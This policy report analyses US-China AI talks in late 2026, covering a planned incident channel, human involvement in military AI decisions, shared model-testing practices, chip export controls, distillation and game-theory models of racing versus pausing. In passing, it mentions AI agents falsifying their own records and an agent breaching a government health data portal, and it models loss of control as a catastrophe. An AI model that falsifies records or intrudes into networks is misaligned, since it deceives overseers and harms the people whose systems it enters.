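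On 20 November Trump told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump's tone had still changed since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails. Between then and November, his party had lost the midterms, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

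Bessent announced the commitment on military decisions the same day, in an interview with CNBC. He called it one of the main achievements of the trip.

### The exchange due in November

Officials and outside experts had expected the next round of the dialogue to take place around the Shenzhen summit. Instead, the two governments confirmed a separate session for 27 November, according to a 21 November report in United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Their teams had been discussing the agenda and participants in person and online, again as part of the trade consultations. The newspaper named no delegates and quoted no Chinese official. Its report is evidence of a firm plan, but it predates the session and so cannot show whether the delegates met or what they decided.

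Experts cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had suggested that the two sides could show they were serious simply by exchanging information about recent incidents, their safety practices and their assessments of the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. For the incident channel, the two governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident and name an office in each capital to answer.

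### The commitments side by side

| Commitment | American wording | Chinese wording | Written down? | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | An official summary echoed the point | Yes, by both governments | How far AI may advise the person who decides |
| Regular dialogue (September 2026) | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Yes, by both governments | The agenda, the participants and how often they meet |
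| Incident channel (September 2026) | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents | Yes, by both governments | What counts as an incident, who runs the channel and how soon to reply |
| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026) | Bessent "expect[s] to exchange best practices" on tests before release | Absent from the September summary and the Shenzhen readout | Only in Bessent's prepared remarks | Which tests, and whether to share results as well as methods |
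| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent: "no major military operation" without a human involved | No specific wording; Xi wants AI always under human control | No; it rests on Bessent's spoken account | "Major", "involved" and the status of operations already under way |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump: "some joint guardrails, the two of us" | Communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks | Only the general Chinese sentence | The content, the timetable and who must comply |

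### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent described the military commitment in three ways in one interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last version is in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The difference matters because a single drone's choice of target would be covered by "any" but might not count as "major".

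"Involved" is also weaker than "human control", the phrase used in the 2024 promise. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of a hundred targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. If the rule applies only when an operation is launched, a general could order an attack and let AI choose every target afterwards. The words "operation" and "launched" also fit defensive systems poorly, because some must fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can react.

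The commitment would cover much more than nuclear weapons, so it would be a real advance if both governments put it in writing. For now there are reasons for caution, because China's readout contains only Xi's general sentence about human control, and the White House did not answer when Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times, asked for more detail. Each government would also still have to turn the promise into orders for its armed forces, and United Daily News's list of the officials who accompanied the two leaders in Shenzhen includes finance, trade and foreign ministers but no defence minister from either country.

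On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American armed forces' use of AI and drones. That need not break the promise, since people could still decide when to start an operation, but it gives the Pentagon a reason to interpret it narrowly. Congress has not passed the two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI.

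In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, signed a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Sun Chenghao's proposal that Russia join the 2024 promise would fit easily into that dialogue.

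### Exchanging methods for testing models

A shared approach to testing could help both countries without requiring much trust between them. The Carnegie Endowment compares it to crash tests for cars. It adds that AI tests are still new, technically complex and mostly unstandardised in both countries, and that a model can change after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. American and Chinese scientists could therefore learn from each other's mistakes even if neither country gave the other access to its models.

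Washington and Beijing would find some testing methods easier to share than others. A way to measure whether a model deceives its supervisors is useful to both countries and reveals little sensitive information. A realistic test of hacking ability is more sensitive because it contains working attacks, and the NSA keeps its own benchmark secret even from American companies.

Bessent also spoke only of testing models "before their release". To deal with rogue agents, which he named as a risk in September, negotiators will have to include models that companies use only internally, like the main one in the July attack.

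### How the incident channel would work

AI agents running in an American laboratory could plausibly break into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Australia said this year that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

Someone first has to notice the problem. The laboratory may see strange traffic leaving its computers, or the hospital may see it arriving, but each sees only part of what is happening. The laboratory's own records may also be unreliable, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs in July.

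The laboratory then needs to tell the US government. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Trump's AI orders don't require such reports, so officials in Washington might first hear about the break-in from Beijing.

Next, officials in Washington have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to China. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Washington would report the Chengdu break-in at once under Triolo's threshold, but under Chan's it might wait until the hospital had to turn patients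 away. A low threshold gives earlier warning but could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. They could send minor cases in a regular bulletin and save the urgent channel for attacks still under way.

The message would need to state what happened, when it began, whether anyone intended it and what the laboratory was doing to stop it. Technical staff in Beijing would compare this with the hospital's records, reply with what they could see and ask questions. The laboratory would shut down the agents, and Washington would confirm that it had. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that the two leaders should hear quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

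The biggest weakness is that a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Beijing would have no reason to believe the attack was an accident unless the message included something its experts could check, such as the internet addresses the agents were using. Those details might also reveal how the laboratory's network is built or how the agents got in. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but will last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

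Officials may also say nothing, to avoid embarrassment or to hide how capable an unreleased model is. AI agents can act so fast that a warning arrives after the damage if a minister has to approve it first.

The channel might be more useful for asking about an attack than for volunteering a confession. If officials in Beijing detected an attack from American computers, they could ask Washington about it before retaliating. But the two governments would need to agree on how quickly to reply, because a long silence would look like guilt.

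This procedure covers accidents better than deliberate attacks, which Sisson treats as a separate category. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank, Beijing could not switch off the copies they had downloaded. Beijing might still help trace the attackers, but that is ordinary police work and depends on how willing the two countries are to help each other.

Xiao Qian has suggested joint or parallel exercises on AI scenarios, as well as talks on common terminology, according to AI Safety in China. An exercise based on the Chengdu case would quickly show whether each government had someone on duty who could read the message and was allowed to answer it.

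### What older hotlines suggest

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline. During the crisis, American officials had needed about half a day to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and opened it that August. It was nicknamed the "red telephone" but was a pair of teleprinter links. Each side typed in its own language, which allowed time for translation and for leaders to think. Operators tested the line every hour.

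The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Soviet commanders could check the message against what they saw. Similarly, a government explaining an AI incident would need the other side to already have evidence that supported the explanation.

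The hotline did not commit the United States or the Soviet Union to report anything. In 1971, eight years after setting it up, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China may need a similar rule sooner, because they have no list of AI incidents that would call for notification as obviously as an unexplained nuclear explosion.

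China's record with military lines is less encouraging. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials had trouble for hours getting their Chinese counterparts to take their calls, although a hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998. The defence ministries added a telephone link in 2008. In August 2022 Beijing suspended several military channels in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until November 2023.

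Washington tends to treat crisis lines as a safeguard for periods of tension, while Beijing has often treated them as a benefit of good relations that it can withdraw in protest. Some Chinese strategists argue that the lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. Beijing could suspend the AI incident channel in a crisis over Taiwan, when a misread AI incident would be most dangerous. Routine use by technical staff might protect the channel better than reserving it for ministers, because Beijing would be less tempted to cancel a junior engineer's daily test message. The armed forces' planned memorandum is also important, because officers who detect an attack on a military network will probably use their own channel first.

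### What the agreements leave out

The dialogue and the exchange of testing practices are ways to share information, and the incident channel would carry warnings. The promises about nuclear weapons and military operations restrict particular uses of AI. The two governments have announced no limits on AI development, so both countries can keep every commitment in the table while building superintelligence as fast as they can.

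The Trump administration has been open about still competing with China on superintelligence (SI). Asked how the military commitment fitted with the race, Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called American laboratories "our shield" against foreign SI and said there was "no turning back on this", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). After announcing the joint guardrails, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

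Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, concluded in Global Times that Washington wants to manage risks jointly with Beijing while keeping its technological advantage. That seems a fair description of the American position. Such an arrangement can work for risks such as a misread accident, where neither side gains from the other's mistake, but it is much harder to extend to a limit on development, which would directly affect who is ahead.

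The joint guardrails are the only item that might become such a limit, because nobody has defined them. Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A pause in training more capable models might well do that, because the stock market depends so heavily on AI.

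## Do chip export controls help or hinder an agreement?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. If the two governments ever agreed to limit AI development, they would have to decide what to do about these controls, which already limit China alone. Some Americans who want a slowdown think the controls make it possible. Others would give up the controls in exchange for a slowdown, or blame them for China's distrust.

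### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. Exporters need its licence to send chips above a set performance level to China. They also need one to sell these chips to Chinese-headquartered companies in any other country, as the bureau reminded sellers in guidance dated 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The bureau also keeps an Entity List of companies it considers security risks, and it usually refuses licences for sales to them. In September 2025 it extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*, 2026), but six weeks later it suspended that extension for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

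In January 2026 the bureau changed its published policy for judging licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to buyers in China. It replaced a "presumption of denial", under which officials start from a refusal, with "case-by-case review", under which they weigh each sale on its merits. The H200 is the best chip of the generation before Nvidia's current Blackwell line. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called it six times better than the best chip then available to China.

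The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for chip sales to China. The exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and that total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must check samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to avoid renting the chips to anyone under a ban. Officials can still refuse a sale that meets every condition.

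These conditions protect American supply and help keep the chips away from banned users. None requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or report accidents, so Washington relaxed one of its main controls without seeking anything for AI safety in return.

### The easing of 2025 and the rule of November 2026

In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August Trump had reversed the ban in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to Fortune's *U.S.-China chip war*. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that he had first asked for 20%. In December he approved sales of the H200 in exchange for a 25% share, which FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) called a "pay-to-play scheme".

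Money was only part of the reason. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that China had "spooked" Washington by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Trump has therefore shown that he will bargain over chip controls, though for revenue and minerals. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune that the August deal seemed to rest on "political whim" rather than any calculation of China's military power.

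Chinese companies could also rent American chips instead of buying them. A 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for" a company based in China, but left unclear whether that included chips the company only rented. Data centres in south-east Asia bought huge numbers of chips and leased the computing power to Chinese customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected such rentals to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts the share at two-fifths. Both figures are estimates, because nobody measures the trade directly.

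On 16 November 2026 the administration moved to close this route. The new rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day. Exporters now need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed can also need authorisation if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content,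 such as those used by online shops.

Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets the licensing rule's reporting requirements.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told ChinaTalk that the rule closes "multiple real loopholes" but is imperfect. It does not cover data centers inside the United States, so Chinese companies could move their rentals from Malaysia to northern Virginia. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed.

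That same week Trump told Fox News that he might let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent had suggested a similar wait of 12 or 24 months in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI GPUs are restricted*. Neither man was announcing a policy, but if they meant it, the administration wants to keep China a generation or two behind rather than deny it powerful chips permanently.

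### A divided industry and a divided cabinet

A president who wants to help the AI industry has to choose between two parts of it. Nvidia, on one side, wants to sell its chips to China. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). Huang argues that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* finds this unconvincing, because China is already dependent enough to smuggle the chips and is investing heavily in its own anyway.

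Some American AI developers oppose selling the chips to China. A column in The Washington Times in May described them as "furiously lobbying" to keep the chips out of Chinese data centres because they feared the competition. They also need the chips themselves. McGuire argued in May that every extra Nvidia chip sold to China meant one fewer for American firms, and so a smaller lead, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* (2026). Anthropic has long presented chip controls as a security measure, but they also handicap its Chinese competitors.

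Trump's cabinet is split too. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November and asked why he had not put Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China, on the Entity List. The Commerce Department denies the exchange took place, and Megaspeed says it obeys American export law. But the department had not added any company to the list in more than a year.

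The dispute became public the following week. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing denies she was a spy. Huang has since returned as chief executive, with Trump's encouragement. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) reports that, the day after the resignation, Bessent said he was "frustrated" with Commerce because Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. Bessent's account is hard to reconcile with Trump's approval of the more capable H200.

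When the new rule came out three days later, the Commerce Department credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Trump said that one side in the dispute "wants to be friendly with China and one wants to have a blowup", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. He called both views acceptable.

Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with Beijing, so China is discussing AI safety with the official who has pushed hardest for tighter chip controls. The Americans have tried to keep AI safety and chip controls separate. In September Greer said the US side had taken all national security controls "off the table" in the trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

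### How far ahead is the United States?

The value of the controls depends partly on the size of the American lead, which Trump puts at a year or more. Recent estimates of that lead differ mainly because they measure different things. Hardware figures collected by the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, show a far larger gap than comparisons of finished models.

| What is compared | Date | Estimate | Method |
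|---|---|---|---|
| AI and chips together | August 2025 | US ahead by one to two years "at most" | Expert opinion, reported by Fortune |
| Leading models | January 2026 | China "only a matter of months behind" | Judgement of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind |
| Leading models | March 2026 | Best US model 2.7% ahead | User preferences on the Arena benchmark |
| Leading chips | 2026 | Nvidia's five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's | Public data and product plans, cited by the Hudson Institute |
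| Output of AI chips | 2026 | Huawei's capacity about 1–2% of US production | Institute for Progress estimate, cited by the Hudson Institute |

Trump's figure is closer to the opinions of August 2025 than to the model comparisons of 2026. But none of these estimates can properly account for models that companies have not released, which would matter most in a race to superintelligence.

China is only a few months behind, even though its main chipmaker produces so little, partly because Chinese developers don't rely only on Chinese chips. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue says he found in his own research that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese companies have also learned to do more with less hardware.

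The November rule could widen the gap considerably if rented and smuggled chips explain most of China's progress, but it will do less if efficiency explains it. Chinese suppliers are on course for nearly 80% of China's AI server sales this year, according to The Korea Times, but that share is a poor guide to the rule's likely effect because Washington has excluded the best foreign products from the market.

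### Distillation

Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on a huge number of answers collected from a leading model. Chip controls cannot prevent this because only text crosses the border. The developers still need chips for the training, but they avoid much of the expensive trial and error that went into the original model.

American security agencies complained in September about distillation by Chinese companies, and China replied that the practice is common. Neither statement settled how much Chinese companies have gained from distillation. Outsiders find this hard to judge because ordinary customers also send models huge numbers of questions. American companies can check who their users are and block suspicious accounts. A government could go further and restrict foreign access altogether, but when the US government tried that in June,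 Anthropic had to switch off two models for everyone.

Singh reports that Washington is also discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and that a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there were worried. Such restrictions would do more to punish distillation than to prevent it, and would give Beijing another grievance to raise in the talks.

Chinese companies that rely on distillation need stronger American models to copy. If American laboratories slowed down, these companies could still catch up with the last strong model they had access to, but beyond that point they would have to make their own discoveries. American officials complain that China's progress depends on distillation. The more that is true, the less likely China is to overtake the United States during a pause.

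### Controls to buy time

Amodei wants tighter controls because they would make it safer for American companies to slow down before China agrees to do the same. If American laboratories were six months ahead, they could stop for six months before Chinese ones caught up, or for a year if a shortage of chips halved China's rate of progress. On this view, the lead is worth having because it gives companies time for safety research.

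The plan depends on American companies using their lead to slow down. Controls that lengthen the lead while those companies continue at full speed add nothing to safety, and that is roughly the administration's policy. Amodei can ask for both controls and a slowdown, but Trump can adopt the controls alone.

The drawbacks of gaining this extra time may also grow. Charles Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that scarcity makes Chinese companies more dependent on the state for resources, and so more willing to follow its priorities. Just Security published a similar warning that banning even deliberately weakened chips may drive China to innovate and manufacture its own. The hardware figures suggest that this has not yet brought China close to parity. But if the controls work for five years and then fail, they will have been useful only if something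 better has replaced them by then.

### Controls as something to trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose using the controls to get an agreement. They think China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling", a squeeze on China's AI development, to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

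A bargain like this, with chips as the means of throttling, would have to begin with a believable threat. Washington would need to close the remaining gaps in its export controls, including chip rentals inside the United States, and enforce the rules it already has. That would reduce Nvidia's sales, and Beijing could retaliate by withholding rare earths. Beijing might also wait, because Trump dropped his ban on the H20 within months and could drop new restrictions too.

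Next, Washington would have to make an offer, because a threat alone would only give China another reason to build its own chips. The United States could promise to loosen the controls if both countries stopped at the same level of AI capability. China would get enough chips to reach that level and an assurance that the Americans would not go beyond it. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and in return Chinese developers would not overtake American developers who had stopped.

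An American president may not be able to make that offer. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee approved in January, would forbid licences for chips more powerful than the H200 and let Congress block other sales, according to Esposito and Sergi. Supporters want to stop Trump from selling chips for too little in return. But a president who couldn't relax the controls would have nothing to trade, unless Congress wrote an exception for an agreement on AI.

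Exchanging chips for a pause in training would be awkward because chips work for years after delivery, while a government can end a pause at any time. China could resume training once it had the chips, or the United States could find a reason not to deliver them after China had paused. The two sides could reduce these risks by alternating small deliveries with inspections.

Rented computing power would suit such a deal better than chips sold outright, since the operator can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Washington could grant more of the licences in the November rule as China complied. Chinese leaders would probably dislike this arrangement because their companies would depend on computing power that the United States could cut off.

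To last, the agreement would also need penalties that each side could impose if the other cheated. Washington could restore export controls on chips, and Beijing could cut off mineral exports. The American threat will weaken as Chinese chips improve, and Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that it may already value independence above a larger supply of chips. Both governments would also need a way to detect violations before they could punish them.

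Unlike Amodei's plan, Salib and Goldstein's accounts for China's main objection. But it works only if Beijing believes both the president's threats and his promises. Amodei could support the first stage, since he also wants tighter controls, but he would probably object once Washington started handing over chips.

### No chips for safety

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety promises now, as it did in Geneva in 2024, when the Chinese delegation wanted the export controls lifted. He wants narrow talks on extreme risks, which both countries have their own reasons to manage. Chinese researchers have begun testing for those risks without American concessions. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Lab, whose results an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his company's.

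Some opponents of a trade go further and expect Beijing to cheat. An essay published by NIPP (2026), a hawkish think tank, claims that China favours arms control on AI because American companies would obey the rules while the Party made sure Chinese ones did not. The essay compares this to Soviet conduct in the Cold War. Its claim is a good argument against relying on Chinese promises, but a much weaker one against an agreement with inspections. The Center for American Progress argued in September that a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

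Singer's position is most persuasive for the cooperation he has in mind. Better testing protects China whatever the United States does, so Washington doesn't need to offer China anything for it. But a limit on development would require China to give up something valuable, possibly including its chance to take the lead. China might reasonably want something in return, and chips are what it lacks most. Washington could refuse to trade chips for testing and still consider trading them for a verified limit.

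### Controls and trust

Chinese officials describe the controls as hostile acts that damage the relationship. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "economic coercion". China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the understandings between Trump and Xi and warned of countermeasures.

Some Western critics agree. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, from 2025, argues that the controls have blocked an international safety regime, since no rules can work globally without China. It also warns that the controls could raise the risk of war, because Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to a decisive advance using chips made there. It cites Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

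The events of autumn 2026 don't support the simplest version of this argument. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Korea Times that Xi had regularly complained to Biden about export controls, but neither side's early summaries of the September summit mentioned them. He attributes this to Beijing's growing confidence in its own chips. The new rule took effect in November on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI safety, and the two governments then confirmed another session of their dialogue. On 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

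Tighter controls evidently did not stop the talks, but Beijing gives up little by talking. Agreeing to limit development would mean accepting some vulnerability to the United States, and resentment over chips could matter much more then. Beijing also has other reasons to stay calm, including a Party leadership congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that China was showing "some patience" and that its response would depend on how much Chinese companies suffered. Most of those companies do not know yet, because the foreign data centres that serve them have until mid-February to obtain licences, about five weeks after the trade truce is due to expire.

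## When would rivals accept limits?

Even with better relations, the United States and China would limit AI development only if each government concluded that holding back served its own interests, given what it expected the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can help show when holding back would serve those interests. Analysts assign a number to how good or bad each outcome would be for each country. The numbers are guesses, but they make it easier to see which beliefs the case for racing depends on.

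### A worked example

Suppose each country can either race to build superintelligence or restrain itself. If only one races, it wins and gets +10, while the other loses and gets −10. If both race, they finish level, and if both restrain themselves, the balance of power stays the same. In both cases, each country gets 0.

Racing may also cause a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, in which each country loses an amount C no matter who caused it. This example assumes the probability is 10% if one country races and 15% if both do. A 10% chance of losing C is worth −0.10C on average. The table gives the results for the United States, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

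| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 0 | −10 − 0.10C |
| United States races | 10 − 0.10C | −0.15C |

If China restrains itself, the United States gains 10 by racing but adds an expected loss of 0.10C, so racing is the better choice only if C is below 100. If China races and the United States restrains itself, the United States loses the race, which lowers its payoff by 10, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 10%. That reduces its expected loss by 0.05C, so restraint is the better choice only if C is above 200.

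So when C is below 100, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both race and each ends up with −0.15C, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop would not be enough to solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

When C is between 100 and 200, each country does best by copying the other, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If C is 150, the United States should restrain itself if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that China will do the same. If C is 120, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure. Diplomacy can achieve the most in this range, because neither country would want to break an agreement that it expected the other to keep.

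Above 200, restraint is always better. A country would rather lose the race than join it and add another five percentage points to the risk.

If C is 200, catastrophe is 20 times as bad as losing. Human extinction would surely be worse than that, so anyone who accepts these probabilities has a strong reason to favour restraint. People who favour racing are more likely to reject the probabilities. Halving them to 5% and 7.5% would raise the thresholds to 200 and 400.

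Raising the stakes has the same effect. If winning is worth +20 and losing −20, racing against a restrained rival is the better choice until C reaches 200, and restraint is better in every case only when C is above 400. A country that puts C at 150 would have kept an agreement with a partner it trusted, but now it races whatever the partner does. If it puts C at 250, it would previously have held back alone, but now it must be at least 60% sure of its rival's restraint. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" raises the stakes in this way. He could accept every warning about the danger and still race if he thought the winner would gain enough.

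The prize for winning sets the lower threshold, where a country would stop exploiting a restrained rival, and the penalty for losing sets the upper one, where it would stop racing out of fear. Making second place less frightening would therefore reduce the need for trust, even if the prize stayed the same. If the penalty were 5 instead of 10, the upper threshold would fall from 200 to 100, and the range in which trust matters would disappear.

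### Does a second racer add to the danger?

The example assumes that the danger is greater when both countries race than when only one does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, instead assumes that both countries face the full danger as soon as either one speeds up. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

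A country whose rival is already racing therefore gains no safety by holding back. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma when the advantage of moving first outweighs the danger, and a problem of trust when it doesn't. They find no case where restraint is better against a racing rival, however bad the catastrophe. An American who thinks China will build an uncontrollable system anyway reasons this way. But someone who thinks each hurried laboratory adds its own chance of an accident is closer to the worked example, and has a reason to want the United States to slow down even if China doesn't.

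They also study what happens when the two countries choose repeatedly until one develops AGI. In an ordinary repeated game, a country may keep a bargain today because it fears losing the other's cooperation later. AGI would end the game, so this fear is weaker when both countries think AGI is close. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems distant and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. Governments that wait for clear signs of approaching superintelligence may by then have lost one of their reasons to keep a bargain.

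### The Leuven model

The worked example also treats the two countries as equals, which they may not be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a leader and a laggard. Most of them work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their preprint, each country either races or pauses, and four parameters determine which is better:

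- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in compute, research and economic size.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control is measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1, and it can be much larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is meant to capture doubt that the prize exists, since nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible.

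They assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one that wins after pausing has no chance of causing one. They base the 15% on their reading of surveys of AI researchers. In one set of surveys, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These figures are specialists' opinions, and nobody can check them against past cases.

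The model has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both countries pause because the danger outweighs anything they could win. In "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In "Subversion", which can arise only between unequal countries, the leader is so likely to win that it can risk pausing, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake.

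The table below shows the results of the preprint's formulas for several cases. Each figure is the smallest harm from losing control that would lead a country to pause.

| Case | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal countries, winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal countries, winner takes all, uncertainty doubled | 0.8 | 2.2 |
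| Leader with an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard in the same contest | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A pause is easier to accept when the winner's advantage is smaller, as in the worked example. Aditya Sinha pointed out in The New Indian Express in September that Trump's line about winning AI implies the largest possible advantage. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead implies the same.

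The last two rows of the table describe Subversion. If the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6, the laggard pauses too, because it knows the leader will.

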